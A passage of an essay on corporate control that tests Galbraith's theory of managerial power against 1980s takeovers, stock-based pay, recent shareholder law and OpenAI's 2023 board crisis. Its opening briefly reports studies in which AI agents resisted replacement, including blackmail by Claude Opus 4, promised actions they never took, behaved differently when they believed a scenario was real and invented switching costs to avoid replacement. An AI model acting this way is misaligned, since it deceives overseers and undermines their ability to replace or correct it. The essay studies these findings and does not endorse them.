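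In 35 percent of the cases where the agent resisted, it promised to take the step and never did. A large organization asked to close one of its own departments may do the same. Because an agent's actions can differ from what it says, a polite refusal to harm anyone, like the one Thorstad got from GPT-4o, is weak evidence about behavior.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the case that AI systems preserve themselves as "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points that way but has serious flaws, not that the risk is small. The main flaw is that researchers use artificial settings. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, models reading a company's emails came across plans to replace them, and some resorted to blackmail. Zhang and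 colleagues note that Claude Opus 4 did so in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was a test.

### What companies can tell us about AI

Companies with very different products nearly all try to survive and grow. This fits instrumental convergence but doesn't confirm it, because either of two other facts could explain the pattern even if instrumental convergence were false. The staff of all these companies want to keep their jobs, and companies that don't bring in money close, so the ones we can observe are those that did.

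We would learn more from groups of people who have a goal but no careers at stake. A jury has a goal and can plan, but its members want to go home, and juries don't try to stay in session. This suggests that the interests of the staff explain much of why human organizations try to preserve themselves, as Galbraith thought. An AI agent has no income or career to protect, so we can't assume that it will behave like a corporation's staff.

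Companies are also a poor guide to the most dangerous case, an AI with a real chance of nearly absolute power. Even the largest company has competitors, creditors and a government above it, and Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict little under those conditions. So if companies behave moderately, we can't infer that such an AI would too.

Corporate behavior may be relevant for a different reason. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of people defending their jobs and departments. A model that invents switching costs to avoid replacement may be imitating those people rather than reasoning that survival serves its goal. In that case, employees' self-interest would have shaped the model's behavior after all, and developers might be able to reduce the behavior by changing the training data. This would help less with an agent that could work out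 the value of survival for itself.

The corporate record is most useful as evidence of how supervision fails, even if it can't show what an AI will want. Whatever the engineers' motives were, the president of General Electric couldn't overrule them about the toaster because he didn't know enough to check their work. People who supervise AI agents will have the same difficulty whenever the agents know more than they do.

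## The takeovers of the 1980s as a test of whether managers had escaped their owners

Galbraith thought shareholders were in an even worse position than the president of General Electric, since they knew less than he did and each had too few votes to matter. From this he made the testable prediction that the managers of the very largest corporations would be safe from their owners as long as earnings held up.

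Galbraith wrote that a company that lost money would have to go to lenders, and that its shareholders might finally revolt. Later editions of his book conceded that companies "below the level of the very largest" also had to fear a takeover. If profits were mediocre and the shares were cheap, somebody could offer more than the market price and buy enough shares to take control. But he thought nobody could take over a very large company with good earnings, because its shares cost too much in total. He also thought such a company didn't have to earn as much as it could, since nobody would know how much that was.

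He kept this passage in the 1978 edition. Ten years later, a group of investors bought one of the twenty largest industrial companies in the United States. The company was making more than a billion dollars a year.

### Buying votes instead of winning them

Two years before Galbraith's book came out, the legal scholar Henry Manne had described how such a thing could happen. In *Mergers and the market for corporate control* (1965, reprinted in 2009), he argued that control of a company is a valuable asset that people can buy and sell. If managers run a company badly, its share price falls below what the company would be worth under better managers. A buyer can then profit by acquiring the shares, and the votes that come with them, and replacing the managers. The buyer doesn't have to persuade thousands of scattered shareholders to vote against the board. Manne thought this market gave small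 shareholders real power and answered much of what Berle and Means had worried about. His argument depended on the premise, which he stated openly, that the share price closely follows how efficiently the managers run the company.

The managers of the machine company in the earlier example wanted revenue, so they sold 40 machines a week for a weekly profit of $500, when they could have sold 30 and made $600. If investors value the company at ten times its yearly profit, it is worth $260,000 under these managers and $312,000 under managers who maximize profit. A buyer who pays $286,000, or 10 percent above the market price, gives the shareholders a gain of $26,000 and makes another $26,000 by cutting sales to 30 machines a week. Customers then pay $70 for a machine instead of $60.

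We can use the same numbers to see how much freedom managers keep. If shareholders refuse to sell for less than 20 percent above the market price, the buyer has nothing to gain, and the managers can go on selling 40 machines. Buyers in the 1980s often paid 30 percent or more above the market price, so managers could give up a good deal of profit before anyone had a reason to remove them.

In 1976 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained why managers would give up profit. A manager who owns the whole company pays the full cost of a corporate jet. If he sells 90 percent of the shares, he pays only ten cents of each dollar it costs and still has the use of it. Jensen and Meckling called the resulting losses agency costs, which included what owners spend on watching the manager, what the manager spends on reassuring them, and the waste that remains. Their theory suggested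 giving managers a bigger stake in the company.

Few people could raise the money to buy a large corporation until the 1980s, when Michael Milken of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert found buyers for large amounts of junk bonds. These bonds pay high interest because rating agencies consider them risky. They helped finance leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy all of a company's shares mostly with borrowed money that the company itself has to repay.

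Suppose investors buy a company that earns $110 million a year before interest. They pay $1 billion, using $100 million of their own money and $900 million borrowed at 10 percent. The company then owes $90 million a year in interest, which leaves $20 million for the investors. If the managers raise earnings by a tenth, to $121 million, the investors' share grows by more than half, to $31 million. If earnings fall by a fifth, to $88 million, the company can't pay its interest.

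Debt on this scale removed the protection Galbraith had thought most important, because the earnings that had kept managers independent now went to the lenders.

The shareholders had changed as well. Large institutions such as pension and mutual funds owned under 30 percent of American shares in 1980 and over half by 1996. An individual might keep shares out of habit or loyalty, but a fund manager whose clients compared returns every year had good reason to accept a high offer. A bidder could also buy a large block of shares from a few funds much faster than from thousands of households.

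### RJR Nabisco

RJR Nabisco made Camel cigarettes, Oreo cookies and Ritz crackers. It was the nineteenth-largest American industrial company and had earned about $1.2 billion in 1987. It also spent money in some of the ways that Jensen and Meckling would have expected. It kept ten aircraft and employed 36 pilots, and it put more than $300 million into a smokeless cigarette that smokers disliked.

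In October 1988 RJR Nabisco's chief executive, F. Ross Johnson, told the board that he and a few colleagues wanted to buy the company with the help of the investment bank Shearson Lehman Hutton. They would put in little of their own money and receive 8.5 percent of the new company, and more if it did well. The buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts (KKR) made a higher offer four days later, and a committee of outside directors held an auction.

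| Date in 1988 | Price per share | Who set or offered it | Value of about 228 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19 | about $56 | The stock market | $12.8 billion |
| October 20 | $75 | Johnson's group | $17.1 billion |
| October 24 | $90 | KKR | $20.5 billion |
| November 30 | $112 | Johnson's group | $25.5 billion |
| November 30 | $109 | KKR, whose offer the board accepted | $24.9 billion |

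The board accepted KKR's offer, the lower of the two final ones, because both included new securities of uncertain value and its bankers considered the offers about equal. KKR had also promised to keep more of the company together and to leave the old shareholders a larger stake. Those shareholders gained about $12 billion in six weeks. Johnson lost his job and received about $53 million in severance.

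The takeover of RJR Nabisco contradicts Galbraith's claim that very large, very profitable companies are out of reach. The directors also turned down Johnson, their own chief executive, whereas Galbraith had described boards as ceremonial. But some of the story supports Galbraith. If the board had accepted Johnson's first offer, he and his backers would have paid $17 billion for a company that others were willing to buy for $25 billion. He was plainly not trying to get shareholders the best price, and it took a rival bidder to stop him.

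The chief executive also put this company up for sale himself, so the case doesn't prove that outsiders could attack a corporation of that size. Gulf Oil is better evidence. It was among the ten largest industrial companies in 1980 and was still profitable when T. Boone Pickens, who ran a far smaller oil company, began buying its shares in 1983. He and his partners acquired more than a tenth of them and demanded changes. Gulf's managers escaped him by selling the whole company to Chevron in 1984, for about $13 billion.

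Pickens noticed, without knowing more about finding oil than Gulf's geologists did, that buying shares in Gulf was a cheaper way to acquire a barrel of oil than drilling for it. Galbraith had assumed that outsiders couldn't tell how much more a company might earn because they didn't understand its technical work, but a raider only needed to compare the price of the shares with what the company's oil fields or brands would sell for.

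Such comparisons could also go wrong. KKR had to put another $1.7 billion into RJR Nabisco in 1990, and its investors had earned very little on the deal by the time KKR left in 1995. Most of the gain went to the shareholders who sold in 1988.

### Which companies were taken over

From 1984 to 1990, American companies outside finance retired over $500 billion more in shares than they issued, mostly by borrowing to buy the shares. Between 1980 and 1990, more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest industrial companies, received takeover bids, according to the sociologists Gerald Davis and Suzanne Stout.

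*The Value of Corporate Takeovers* classified 1,158 corporations by what happened to them between January 1980 and July 1988. Hostile bidders, meaning those opposed by the target's managers, had tried to buy 19.7 percent of them, and another 20.7 percent were targets of friendly takeovers. Some accounts of the decade state that nearly half of all major American companies received a hostile bid, which is probably too high. But even a one-in-five chance of a hostile bid within nine years is far from the security that Galbraith described.

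Mitchell and Mulherin (1996), in *The impact of industry shocks on takeover and restructuring activity*, compared 51 industries between 1982 and 1989 and found that takeovers and restructurings were most common in those that had suffered the largest economic shocks. These shocks probably included deregulation and the rise and fall of the oil price. If bidders had aimed only to punish bad managers, the bids should have been spread more evenly, since every industry has bad managers.

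*Alternative Mechanisms for Corporate Control* (1988) supports the same conclusion. Among Fortune 500 firms, those that replaced their own top managers had done worse than others in the same industry, while targets of hostile takeovers were concentrated in industries that were in trouble as a whole. A board can see when its chief executive is doing worse than competitors, but that comparison doesn't help when the whole industry is making the same mistake. These findings partly defend Galbraith, who had said managers were safe only while earnings held up.

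Galbraith's four standard examples, General Motors, Exxon, IBM and General Electric, also came through the decade without a hostile bid. The boards of two of them revolted a little later. General Motors forced out its chief executive in October 1992, and IBM's chief executive announced his departure in January 1993. Both companies had been losing billions of dollars, and large shareholders had been complaining for some time. This is close to what Galbraith said would happen if earnings failed.

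The takeovers of the 1980s showed that Galbraith had treated two dangers to managers as one. Shareholders revolt when a company is doing badly, but a takeover requires only that somebody thinks the company could be worth much more than its shares cost. This can be true even of a company that is doing well.

By 1985 Galbraith was explaining takeovers as a way for managers to gain growth, power and prestige. This fits many buyers. Chevron became far bigger by acquiring Gulf, and studies of mergers have generally found that the buyer's shareholders gain little or nothing. Galbraith's explanation doesn't fit the leveraged buyouts, whose new owners usually sold divisions and cut spending to pay off the debt from the buyout.

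### How managers defended themselves

Managers fought back with the poison pill, which the lawyer Martin Lipton invented in 1982. It gives every shareholder except an unwelcome bidder the right to buy new shares cheaply once the bidder's stake passes a certain size. Suppose a company has 100 shares worth $10 each and a bidder buys 20 of them. The pill lets the owners of the other 80 buy one new share for $5 for every share they hold. If they all do, there are 180 shares and the company has $400 more in cash, so each share is worth about $7.78. The bidder's stake shrinks from 20 percent to about 11 percent and loses more than a fifth of its value.

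Hardly any bidder has set off a poison pill. The pill is meant to make bidders negotiate with the board, which can cancel it. Delaware's highest court upheld it in 1985. More large companies incorporate in Delaware than in any other state, so the ruling settled whether the pill was legal for most of them.

State legislatures also helped managers, often because a local employer was under attack. Between 1985 and 1991, thirty states passed laws that made a hostile buyer wait several years before merging with the target or selling its assets to pay for the deal. These laws challenged the belief that states compete for corporations by offering efficient rules. *The Market for Corporate Control*, in the Cato Review of Business & Government, suggested that no other issue had tested that belief so severely. Managers have a large say in where a company incorporates, which gives states a reason to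 favor them.

The laws also gave economists a natural experiment, because a company can incorporate in one state and run factories in another. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared factories in the same place whose parent companies came under different takeover laws. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), they reported that managers protected from takeovers paid higher wages, especially to white-collar staff. These managers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell.

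This is some of the best evidence on what managers do when owners can't easily control them. Galbraith expected such managers to look after their colleagues and pursue growth. They did look after their colleagues, but they didn't pursue growth, and behaved more like the complacent steel executives he added to his theory in 1985.

A weakness of this result is that an earlier study, published by Robert Comment and William Schwert in 1995, found no effect of poison pills and state laws on the number of takeovers. If the laws didn't make takeovers less likely, it is odd that they changed what managers did. Perhaps managers felt safer than they were. But contested bids did become rarer. Managers opposed between 20 and 40 percent of the public offers for their companies' shares in the 1980s, and 15 percent or fewer in the 1990s.

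### The case that Galbraith was refuted

Hostile takeovers may have declined because managers no longer needed the threat of one to make them serve shareholders. About a fifth of a typical chief executive's pay depended on the share price in 1980, and about half did by 1994, mostly because boards had granted stock options. In 1997 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives that had opposed raiders throughout the 1980s, declared that managers and directors owed their first duty to shareholders. This doctrine of shareholder value had spread from the buyout firms to almost every large company in about fifteen years.

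The historian Robert Skidelsky thought that events had destroyed Galbraith's theory. In *Whatever happened to the New Industrial State?*, a review of Galbraith's book *The Good Society*, he pointed out that Galbraith had stopped using the word "technostructure". Galbraith now described managers as committed to maximizing profit and even the largest firms as exposed to bankruptcy. Skidelsky complained that Galbraith didn't admit he had ever thought otherwise. That is a little unfair, because Galbraith had listed several of his mistakes in 1985, but he never explained what was left of the theory without the technostructure.

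Companies that went through buyouts seem to have improved. Their chief executives' average stake rose from 1.4 percent of the shares to 6.4 percent. An executive with that average stake lost $64 for every $1,000 that shareholders lost, while the chairman of General Motors in Galbraith's day lost 17 cents. Operating profits rose, even in the late 1980s, when buyers paid so much that about a third of the buyouts ended in default.

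In 1988, for example, the Canadian developer Robert Campeau bought the department-store group Federated for $7.67 billion, and later went bankrupt. The economist Steven Kaplan calculated that Federated had been worth $4.25 billion before the deal. By the time it left bankruptcy in 1992, it had returned $5.85 billion, after allowing for the rise in the stock market. The company had therefore become more valuable, but by much less than the premium Campeau paid.

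But higher profits don't always mean greater efficiency. The new owner of the machine company raised its profit by charging customers more. An employer can also raise profit by cutting wages. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?* reviews the research on mergers and concludes that the market for corporate control does not meaningfully discipline managers who perform badly.

The 1960s also give reason to doubt that managers were free and wasteful until raiders stopped them. The American economy grew very fast in that decade. Managers were building conglomerates, groups of unrelated businesses that raiders later broke up, but so were families who controlled their own companies, and the stock market mostly approved. Much of what looked like managers' self-interest in 1985 may therefore have been a fashion that owners had shared.

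### The case that policy changed

James Galbraith, the economist's son, defends the book differently. In a foreword he wrote in 2007, and again in *This 50 Year-Old Economics Book Helps Explain the Corporate Republic*, he argues that it was right about the corporation of its time, but that policy then changed. After Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, it pushed interest rates to around 20 percent. Companies could no longer plan calmly for years ahead, and many had to go to the bankers they had been independent of. His father's only mistake, he writes, was to assume that no government would be crazy enough to raise rates that high.

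James Galbraith adds that the bankers who regained power still couldn't understand the technical work inside a corporation. Their power was "mainly of a destructive kind", because they could squeeze or wreck a business but didn't know how to build a better one. In *The eclipse of The New Industrial State?* (2010), the economist Stephen Dunn also objects to the common view that the elder Galbraith's theory is obsolete, calling that view a travesty.

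Interest rates explain the industrial slump of the early 1980s much better than they explain the takeovers. Buyouts are financed with borrowed money, so high rates should have discouraged them, and rates had fallen by more than half from their peak by the time KKR bought RJR Nabisco. High rates did help raiders in one way. They kept share prices low at the start of the decade, when shares in Gulf and other companies were cheap relative to the companies' assets.

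Other policy changes mattered more directly. In 1982 the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that had let state officials block takeovers, and the Reagan administration relaxed the rules against mergers between competitors. Chevron could hardly have bought Gulf under the merger rules of the 1960s.

Experience abroad also favors policy as the explanation. German and Japanese companies used the same technology and employed the same kinds of specialists, but hostile takeovers of large companies remained almost unknown there in the 1980s. In an interview with Lynn Fries (*Resource Limits to American Capitalism & The Predator State Today*), James Galbraith says Germany, Japan, South Korea and China still resemble his father's account, with industrial companies that keep long-term goals and aren't run by finance.

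This defense considerably weakens the original theory. The elder Galbraith had argued that power passed to specialists because modern technology required it. If a central bank, a court and some new antitrust officials could reverse that shift within ten years, technology had only made it possible. Rules that other people could change had protected the managers he described.

### The case that the share price took control

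In the 1980s, boards began tying managers' pay to a numerical measure of performance, and managers learned to raise that number. Pension funds still didn't give orders to engineers, which casts doubt on the assumption in both accounts that owners regained control.

A stock option shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a chief executive has the right to buy a million shares at $50 each. If the price rises to $60, she makes $10 million. If it falls to $40, she doesn't use the option and loses nothing, while her shareholders lose a fifth of their money. She therefore has good reason to take gambles that shareholders would refuse, whereas Galbraith thought salaried managers were cautious.

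Options also reward executives for luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan showed in 2001 that the pay of oil executives rose with the world price of oil, which none of them controlled. In general, chief executives gained about as much from luck as from improvements they might have caused. If owners were really in charge, they would presumably not pay for luck. The effect was weaker in companies with a large shareholder on the board, so close oversight did make a difference.

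Managers can also influence the number directly. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal published a survey of some 400 American financial executives in 2005. About 80 percent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if this made the company somewhat less valuable.

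The energy company Enron went much further. Its top executives held large amounts of stock and options, and its accounting let it record the expected profits of a long contract as soon as it signed. In 2000 it signed a twenty-year agreement with the video-rental chain Blockbuster to deliver films over the internet. The service barely got beyond a trial in a few cities, but Enron recorded about $110 million in profit from it. The company also hid debts in partnerships that its own finance chief managed. Its shares reached about $90 in August 2000, and it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

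Manne's market offers no protection against this kind of failure. A raider makes money by buying a company whose shares are too cheap. When the shares are too expensive, nobody can profit by buying the company and correcting its accounts, because the correction would lower the value of the shares they had just bought. Jensen, a leading advocate of takeovers and pay in shares, came to accept this. In 2005 he wrote that managers of overvalued companies can meet investors' expectations only by taking foolish risks or cheating, and that pay in shares had made the problem worse.

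James Galbraith blames Enron on the same policies that he blames for the takeovers. When investors demand returns that no normal business can earn and nobody checks the figures, he argues, firms will falsify them. He adds that Enron's complexity made the fraud easy to hide. His father had argued that outsiders couldn't check the work of specialists, such as the engineers designing a toaster at General Electric. At Enron, this helped hide fraud, because outsiders couldn't check the partnerships the accountants had set up.

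Share buybacks are a legal and far more common way to influence earnings per share. Suppose a company earns $1 billion and has 100 million shares, or $10 a share. If it uses spare cash to buy back 5 million shares, earnings per share rise to $10.53, even though the company sells no more than before. An executive whose bonus depends on earnings per share may then collect it. The economist William Lazonick calculated in 2014 that 449 large American companies had spent $2.4 trillion on buybacks between 2003 and 2012, or 54 percent of their profits. Dividends took another 37 percent. He argued that this left little for new products or higher wages.

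Lazonick's figures overstate how much money leaves companies, because companies also issue new shares, many of them to their own employees. Jesse Fried and Charles Wang found that the net payout across all public companies was less than half of profits over a similar period. They also noted that shareholders can invest that money in younger companies. Returning cash to shareholders is also what Jensen wanted managers to do instead of spending it on growth. Large buybacks are therefore good evidence that managers no longer put growth first, whatever their motives.

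The share-price account explains more of the record than the other two do, including why top managers became much richer while they were supposedly losing power. Galbraith's managers, like the djinnee, didn't follow the owners' instructions. After 1990 many managers were more like the monkey's paw, because they followed an instruction to raise the share price that poorly expressed what the owners wanted.

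### Shareholders since 2025

The scattered shareholders Berle and Means described have mostly gone. BlackRock and Vanguard run index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, and each now often holds 7 to 9 percent of a large American company.

Holdings of this size ought to give fund managers power, but the managers have little reason to use it. Suppose a manager has $10 billion of its clients' money in one company and charges them 0.05 percent a year. If it persuades the company to make a change that raises the share price by 1 percent, the clients gain $100 million, and the manager collects an extra $50,000 a year in fees, which wouldn't pay for one analyst. An index fund also can't sell the shares of a company it dislikes while that company remains in the index.

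The funds can still decide a contest that somebody else starts. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment firm with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, won three seats on Exxon's board because the big index managers supported some of its candidates. Exxon had lost $22 billion the year before, so a revolt at one of the largest companies had again followed a failure of earnings.

Since then, the law has moved in the managers' favor. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) warned that big investors who press a company to change its policies could face much heavier disclosure rules. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly stopped meeting companies while they studied the warning. In September, SEC staff let ExxonMobil offer individual shareholders a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. The instruction applies every year until the shareholder cancels it, whereas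 the managers of Bethlehem Steel had to collect new proxies each time.

In November 2025 the SEC's staff also stopped judging most disputes about shareholder proposals for the 2026 season of annual meetings. A company can generally leave a proposal off the ballot by stating that it has a reasonable basis for doing so.

States have also started competing for companies again, this time through their rules on shareholder lawsuits. In January 2024 a Delaware judge canceled a pay package worth about $56 billion that Tesla had given its chief executive, Elon Musk. The shareholder who sued owned nine shares. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas that June. In March 2025 Delaware lawmakers, afraid of losing more companies, made it easier for controlling shareholders to do business with the companies they control and harder for other shareholders to demand internal documents. Delaware's highest court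 restored Musk's package that December.

Texas went further in May 2025. It let companies incorporated there bar shareholders with less than 3 percent of the stock from suing on the company's behalf, and Tesla adopted that limit at once. In a company worth $1 trillion, 3 percent is $30 billion. A second law lets companies with enough ties to the state require anyone who puts forward a shareholder proposal to hold $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the votes. The ordinary federal minimum is $2,000 of stock held for three years.

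These changes protect managers, but many of the people who benefit most are also large owners. Galbraith observed that hardly anyone outside the car industry could name the head of General Motors. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg are among the best-known people in the world, and they also hold large voting stakes in their companies. Some companies issue two classes of shares, one with a single vote per share and the other with ten. A founder who keeps a tenth of the stock as ten-vote shares has 100 votes for every 90 held by all the other shareholders combined. Zuckerberg holds about 13 percent of Meta's shares and about 60 percent of its votes, so no raider can buy the company and no index fund can outvote him.

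Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can choose the board whatever his specialists think. James Galbraith described an earlier founder, Bill Gates, as a useful public image for a company that committees ran. That may be how Microsoft wrote software, but it can't explain Zuckerberg's power over the board.

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved the largest pay package yet tied to the share price, with more than three-quarters of the votes in favor. It could be worth about $1 trillion to Musk. To receive all of it, he has to raise the company's market value to $8.5 trillion and meet a list of goals for cars, robots and profits. He had said he wanted about a quarter of the votes before he built an army of robots at Tesla. The package pays him in shares, so he will also be harder to remove if he meets the targets.

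## OpenAI's board and staff in November 2023

Musk and Zuckerberg are hard to remove because they hold so many votes. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no such protection. The board had a clear legal right to dismiss him, and did so on Friday, November 17, 2023. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to quit. By the following Wednesday Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. The episode is an unusually direct test of Galbraith's claim that power goes to the people who hold an organization's knowledge.

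### A company under a charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Its founders soon wanted far more computing power than donations could buy. Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist, testified years later that "If there is no funding, there is no big computer," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

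In 2019 the nonprofit therefore set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Microsoft put in $13 billion over the next four years. According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft received a share of the profits, a license to use and sell OpenAI's technology, and the right to place 20 of its own employees at OpenAI.

The money didn't buy Microsoft a seat on the board. The nonprofit's directors controlled the whole enterprise, and OpenAI (2023) stressed that the independent ones held no shares in it. Piedmont Exedra reported the testimony of David Schizer, a law professor whom Elon Musk's lawyers hired as an expert witness in a later lawsuit. He told the jury that a nonprofit has no owners, that its directors owe their loyalty to its mission, and that they may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it. Berle and Means had worried about directors whose shareholders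 were too scattered to supervise them, but OpenAI's directors, by the founders' design, had no shareholders to answer to.

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, ran the business, and Sutskever led its research. The other three worked elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner worked at a research center at Georgetown University. The bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning. Three other directors had left earlier that year, which reduced the majority needed from five votes to four.

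The outside directors depended on Altman to tell them what the company was doing. Toner has said that Altman didn't tell the board about the release of ChatGPT beforehand. McCauley testified that the structure could resist pressure from investors only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and that the directors had come to doubt what Altman told them. This was the same principal-agent problem, except that the directors were there to protect a mission instead of shareholders' interests.

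### From Friday to Wednesday

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors. Marketing AI Institute quotes his testimony that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear".

The four directors signed the dismissal on November 16 and told Altman by video call the next day, minutes before they told the public. In their statement, they said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours. Murati became interim chief executive.

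Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors discussed resigning, but late on Sunday they appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, describes text messages in which Murati kept Altman informed that night and wrote, "Sam this is very bad."

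Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft, and offered to hire everyone else at OpenAI. According to The American Bazaar, within 24 hours of the dismissal Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary to employ them. On Monday, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first, and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed.

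The two sides reached an agreement late on Tuesday. Altman returned, and D'Angelo stayed on the board with two new directors, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers. The old directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman didn't get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

In March 2024 the outside law firm that investigated concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. Stokel-Walker notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the investigators blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over AI safety. Toner had complained that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about safety procedures, so the issues of trust and safety are hard to separate. But the case wasn't a simple contest between a cautious board and a greedy company.

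### Why the board gave way

In Galbraith's account of the Manhattan Project, the general was easy to replace but the leading physicists weren't. OpenAI's board faced a similar problem when it fired Sam Altman. The directors found another chief executive within two days, but 745 employees threatened to leave with Altman, and the board couldn't have replaced that many people who knew how to build OpenAI's models.

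That much supports Galbraith, but the rest doesn't fit his theory as well. It implies that specialists wouldn't care so much who was in charge, yet OpenAI's staff used their power to bring back Sam Altman. OpenAI also wasn't a mature corporation in Galbraith's sense, because it couldn't pay for its own growth. It needed Microsoft's computers as well as its own researchers.

The staff also had financial reasons to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. A researcher with shares worth $2 million at that valuation would lose $1.5 million if her colleagues left and the company lost three-quarters of its value, whatever she thought of Altman. She gave up very little by signing the letter, because nobody would have to leave if the threat worked. The share sale went ahead after Altman's return.

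Microsoft also had an investment to protect. Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*, reported that Nadella was demanding changes in how OpenAI was governed during the crisis. Jurors in the later lawsuit saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed possible new directors.

But the order of events suggests that the investors' pressure was not enough by itself. They had asked for Altman all weekend, and the board appointed Shear instead. It gave in only after the staff threatened to leave. Microsoft's shares carried no votes on the matter. Its license and computers were more useful, because staff who moved there could continue much the same work. Nobody wants to be the first to leave in a walkout, and Microsoft removed that difficulty by offering jobs to everyone.

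This made it hard for the directors to hold out. Their duty was to the mission, so in principle they could have let the company collapse rather than leave it in the wrong hands. Murati told Altman that the directors didn't "care if everyone quits". But if everyone had quit, the research would have continued at Microsoft, where the board had no authority. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he feared Altman's dismissal would destroy OpenAI. Signing the letter didn't always mean supporting Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she signed to keep her colleagues from ending up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

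Others blame the board's mistakes for the outcome. The directors didn't consult Microsoft, and its chief executive, Nadella, called the affair "amateur city". They made Murati interim chief executive without making sure she would defend Altman's firing, which she had helped to bring about. Field reports that Toner testified that Murati wanted to know which way the wind was blowing but "didn't realize that she was the wind". Her successor, Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence against Altman.

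The directors kept their plans secret before the dismissal because most of the people they might have consulted worked for Altman. That reason disappeared once they dismissed him on Friday afternoon, but they still didn't explain their decision, perhaps to protect the people who had complained. If they had published some of the evidence and Murati had vouched for it, fewer employees would probably have signed the letter calling for the board to resign.

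But these mistakes explain only why the staff were angry, and most boards can survive an angry staff. OpenAI's couldn't because its employees were so hard to replace and Microsoft had offered them jobs. I think Galbraith's account is therefore the best starting point, as long as we add Microsoft's offer. Without it, the same people might have stayed or scattered among several companies.

### When Ford dismissed Iacocca

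Such a dismissal went differently at the Ford Motor Company in 1978, when Henry Ford II fired Lee Iacocca. Chrysler hired Iacocca within months, and he persuaded several Ford executives to join him. But Ford's engineers didn't leave as a group, and Henry Ford II remained in charge.

The Ford family's votes can't fully explain the difference, because OpenAI's board also had all the legal authority it needed. Engineers who left Ford couldn't take the factories, tools or dealers with them. OpenAI's equivalent of the factories was a set of models and a great many computers, and Microsoft owned the computers and had a license to the models. Staff may be able to defeat the people who legally control their organization only when they can continue the work elsewhere.

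Two companies suggest that rule but are too few to establish it. The OpenAI case is enough to show that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive isn't always sufficient to control a company, but it doesn't show how often such a right fails. Boards often replace chief executives without anyone outside the company noticing, and OpenAI was unusual in having a small staff, a share sale under way and a partner rich enough to hire all its employees.

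### The nonprofit keeps its legal power

The nonprofit kept legal control of OpenAI after the directors' defeat, but in 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended that control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, objected. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, and the beneficiary of OpenAI's nonprofit is all of humanity.

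OpenAI revised its plan, and the two states let it go ahead in October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the business. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) put Microsoft's stake at 27 percent.

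The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) states that only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors as long as it holds these shares, and that it can also remove them. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken those rights. Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) points out that the Foundation would keep this power even if it sold its 26 percent stake. It would then have control without ownership, as Means found that managers informally had at the Pennsylvania Railroad.

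The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists further conditions. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings.

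These rules leave some room for argument about what counts as a safety question. If the company moved a tenth of its computers from safety research to a new product, a director could call that an ordinary business decision and consider shareholders' interests.

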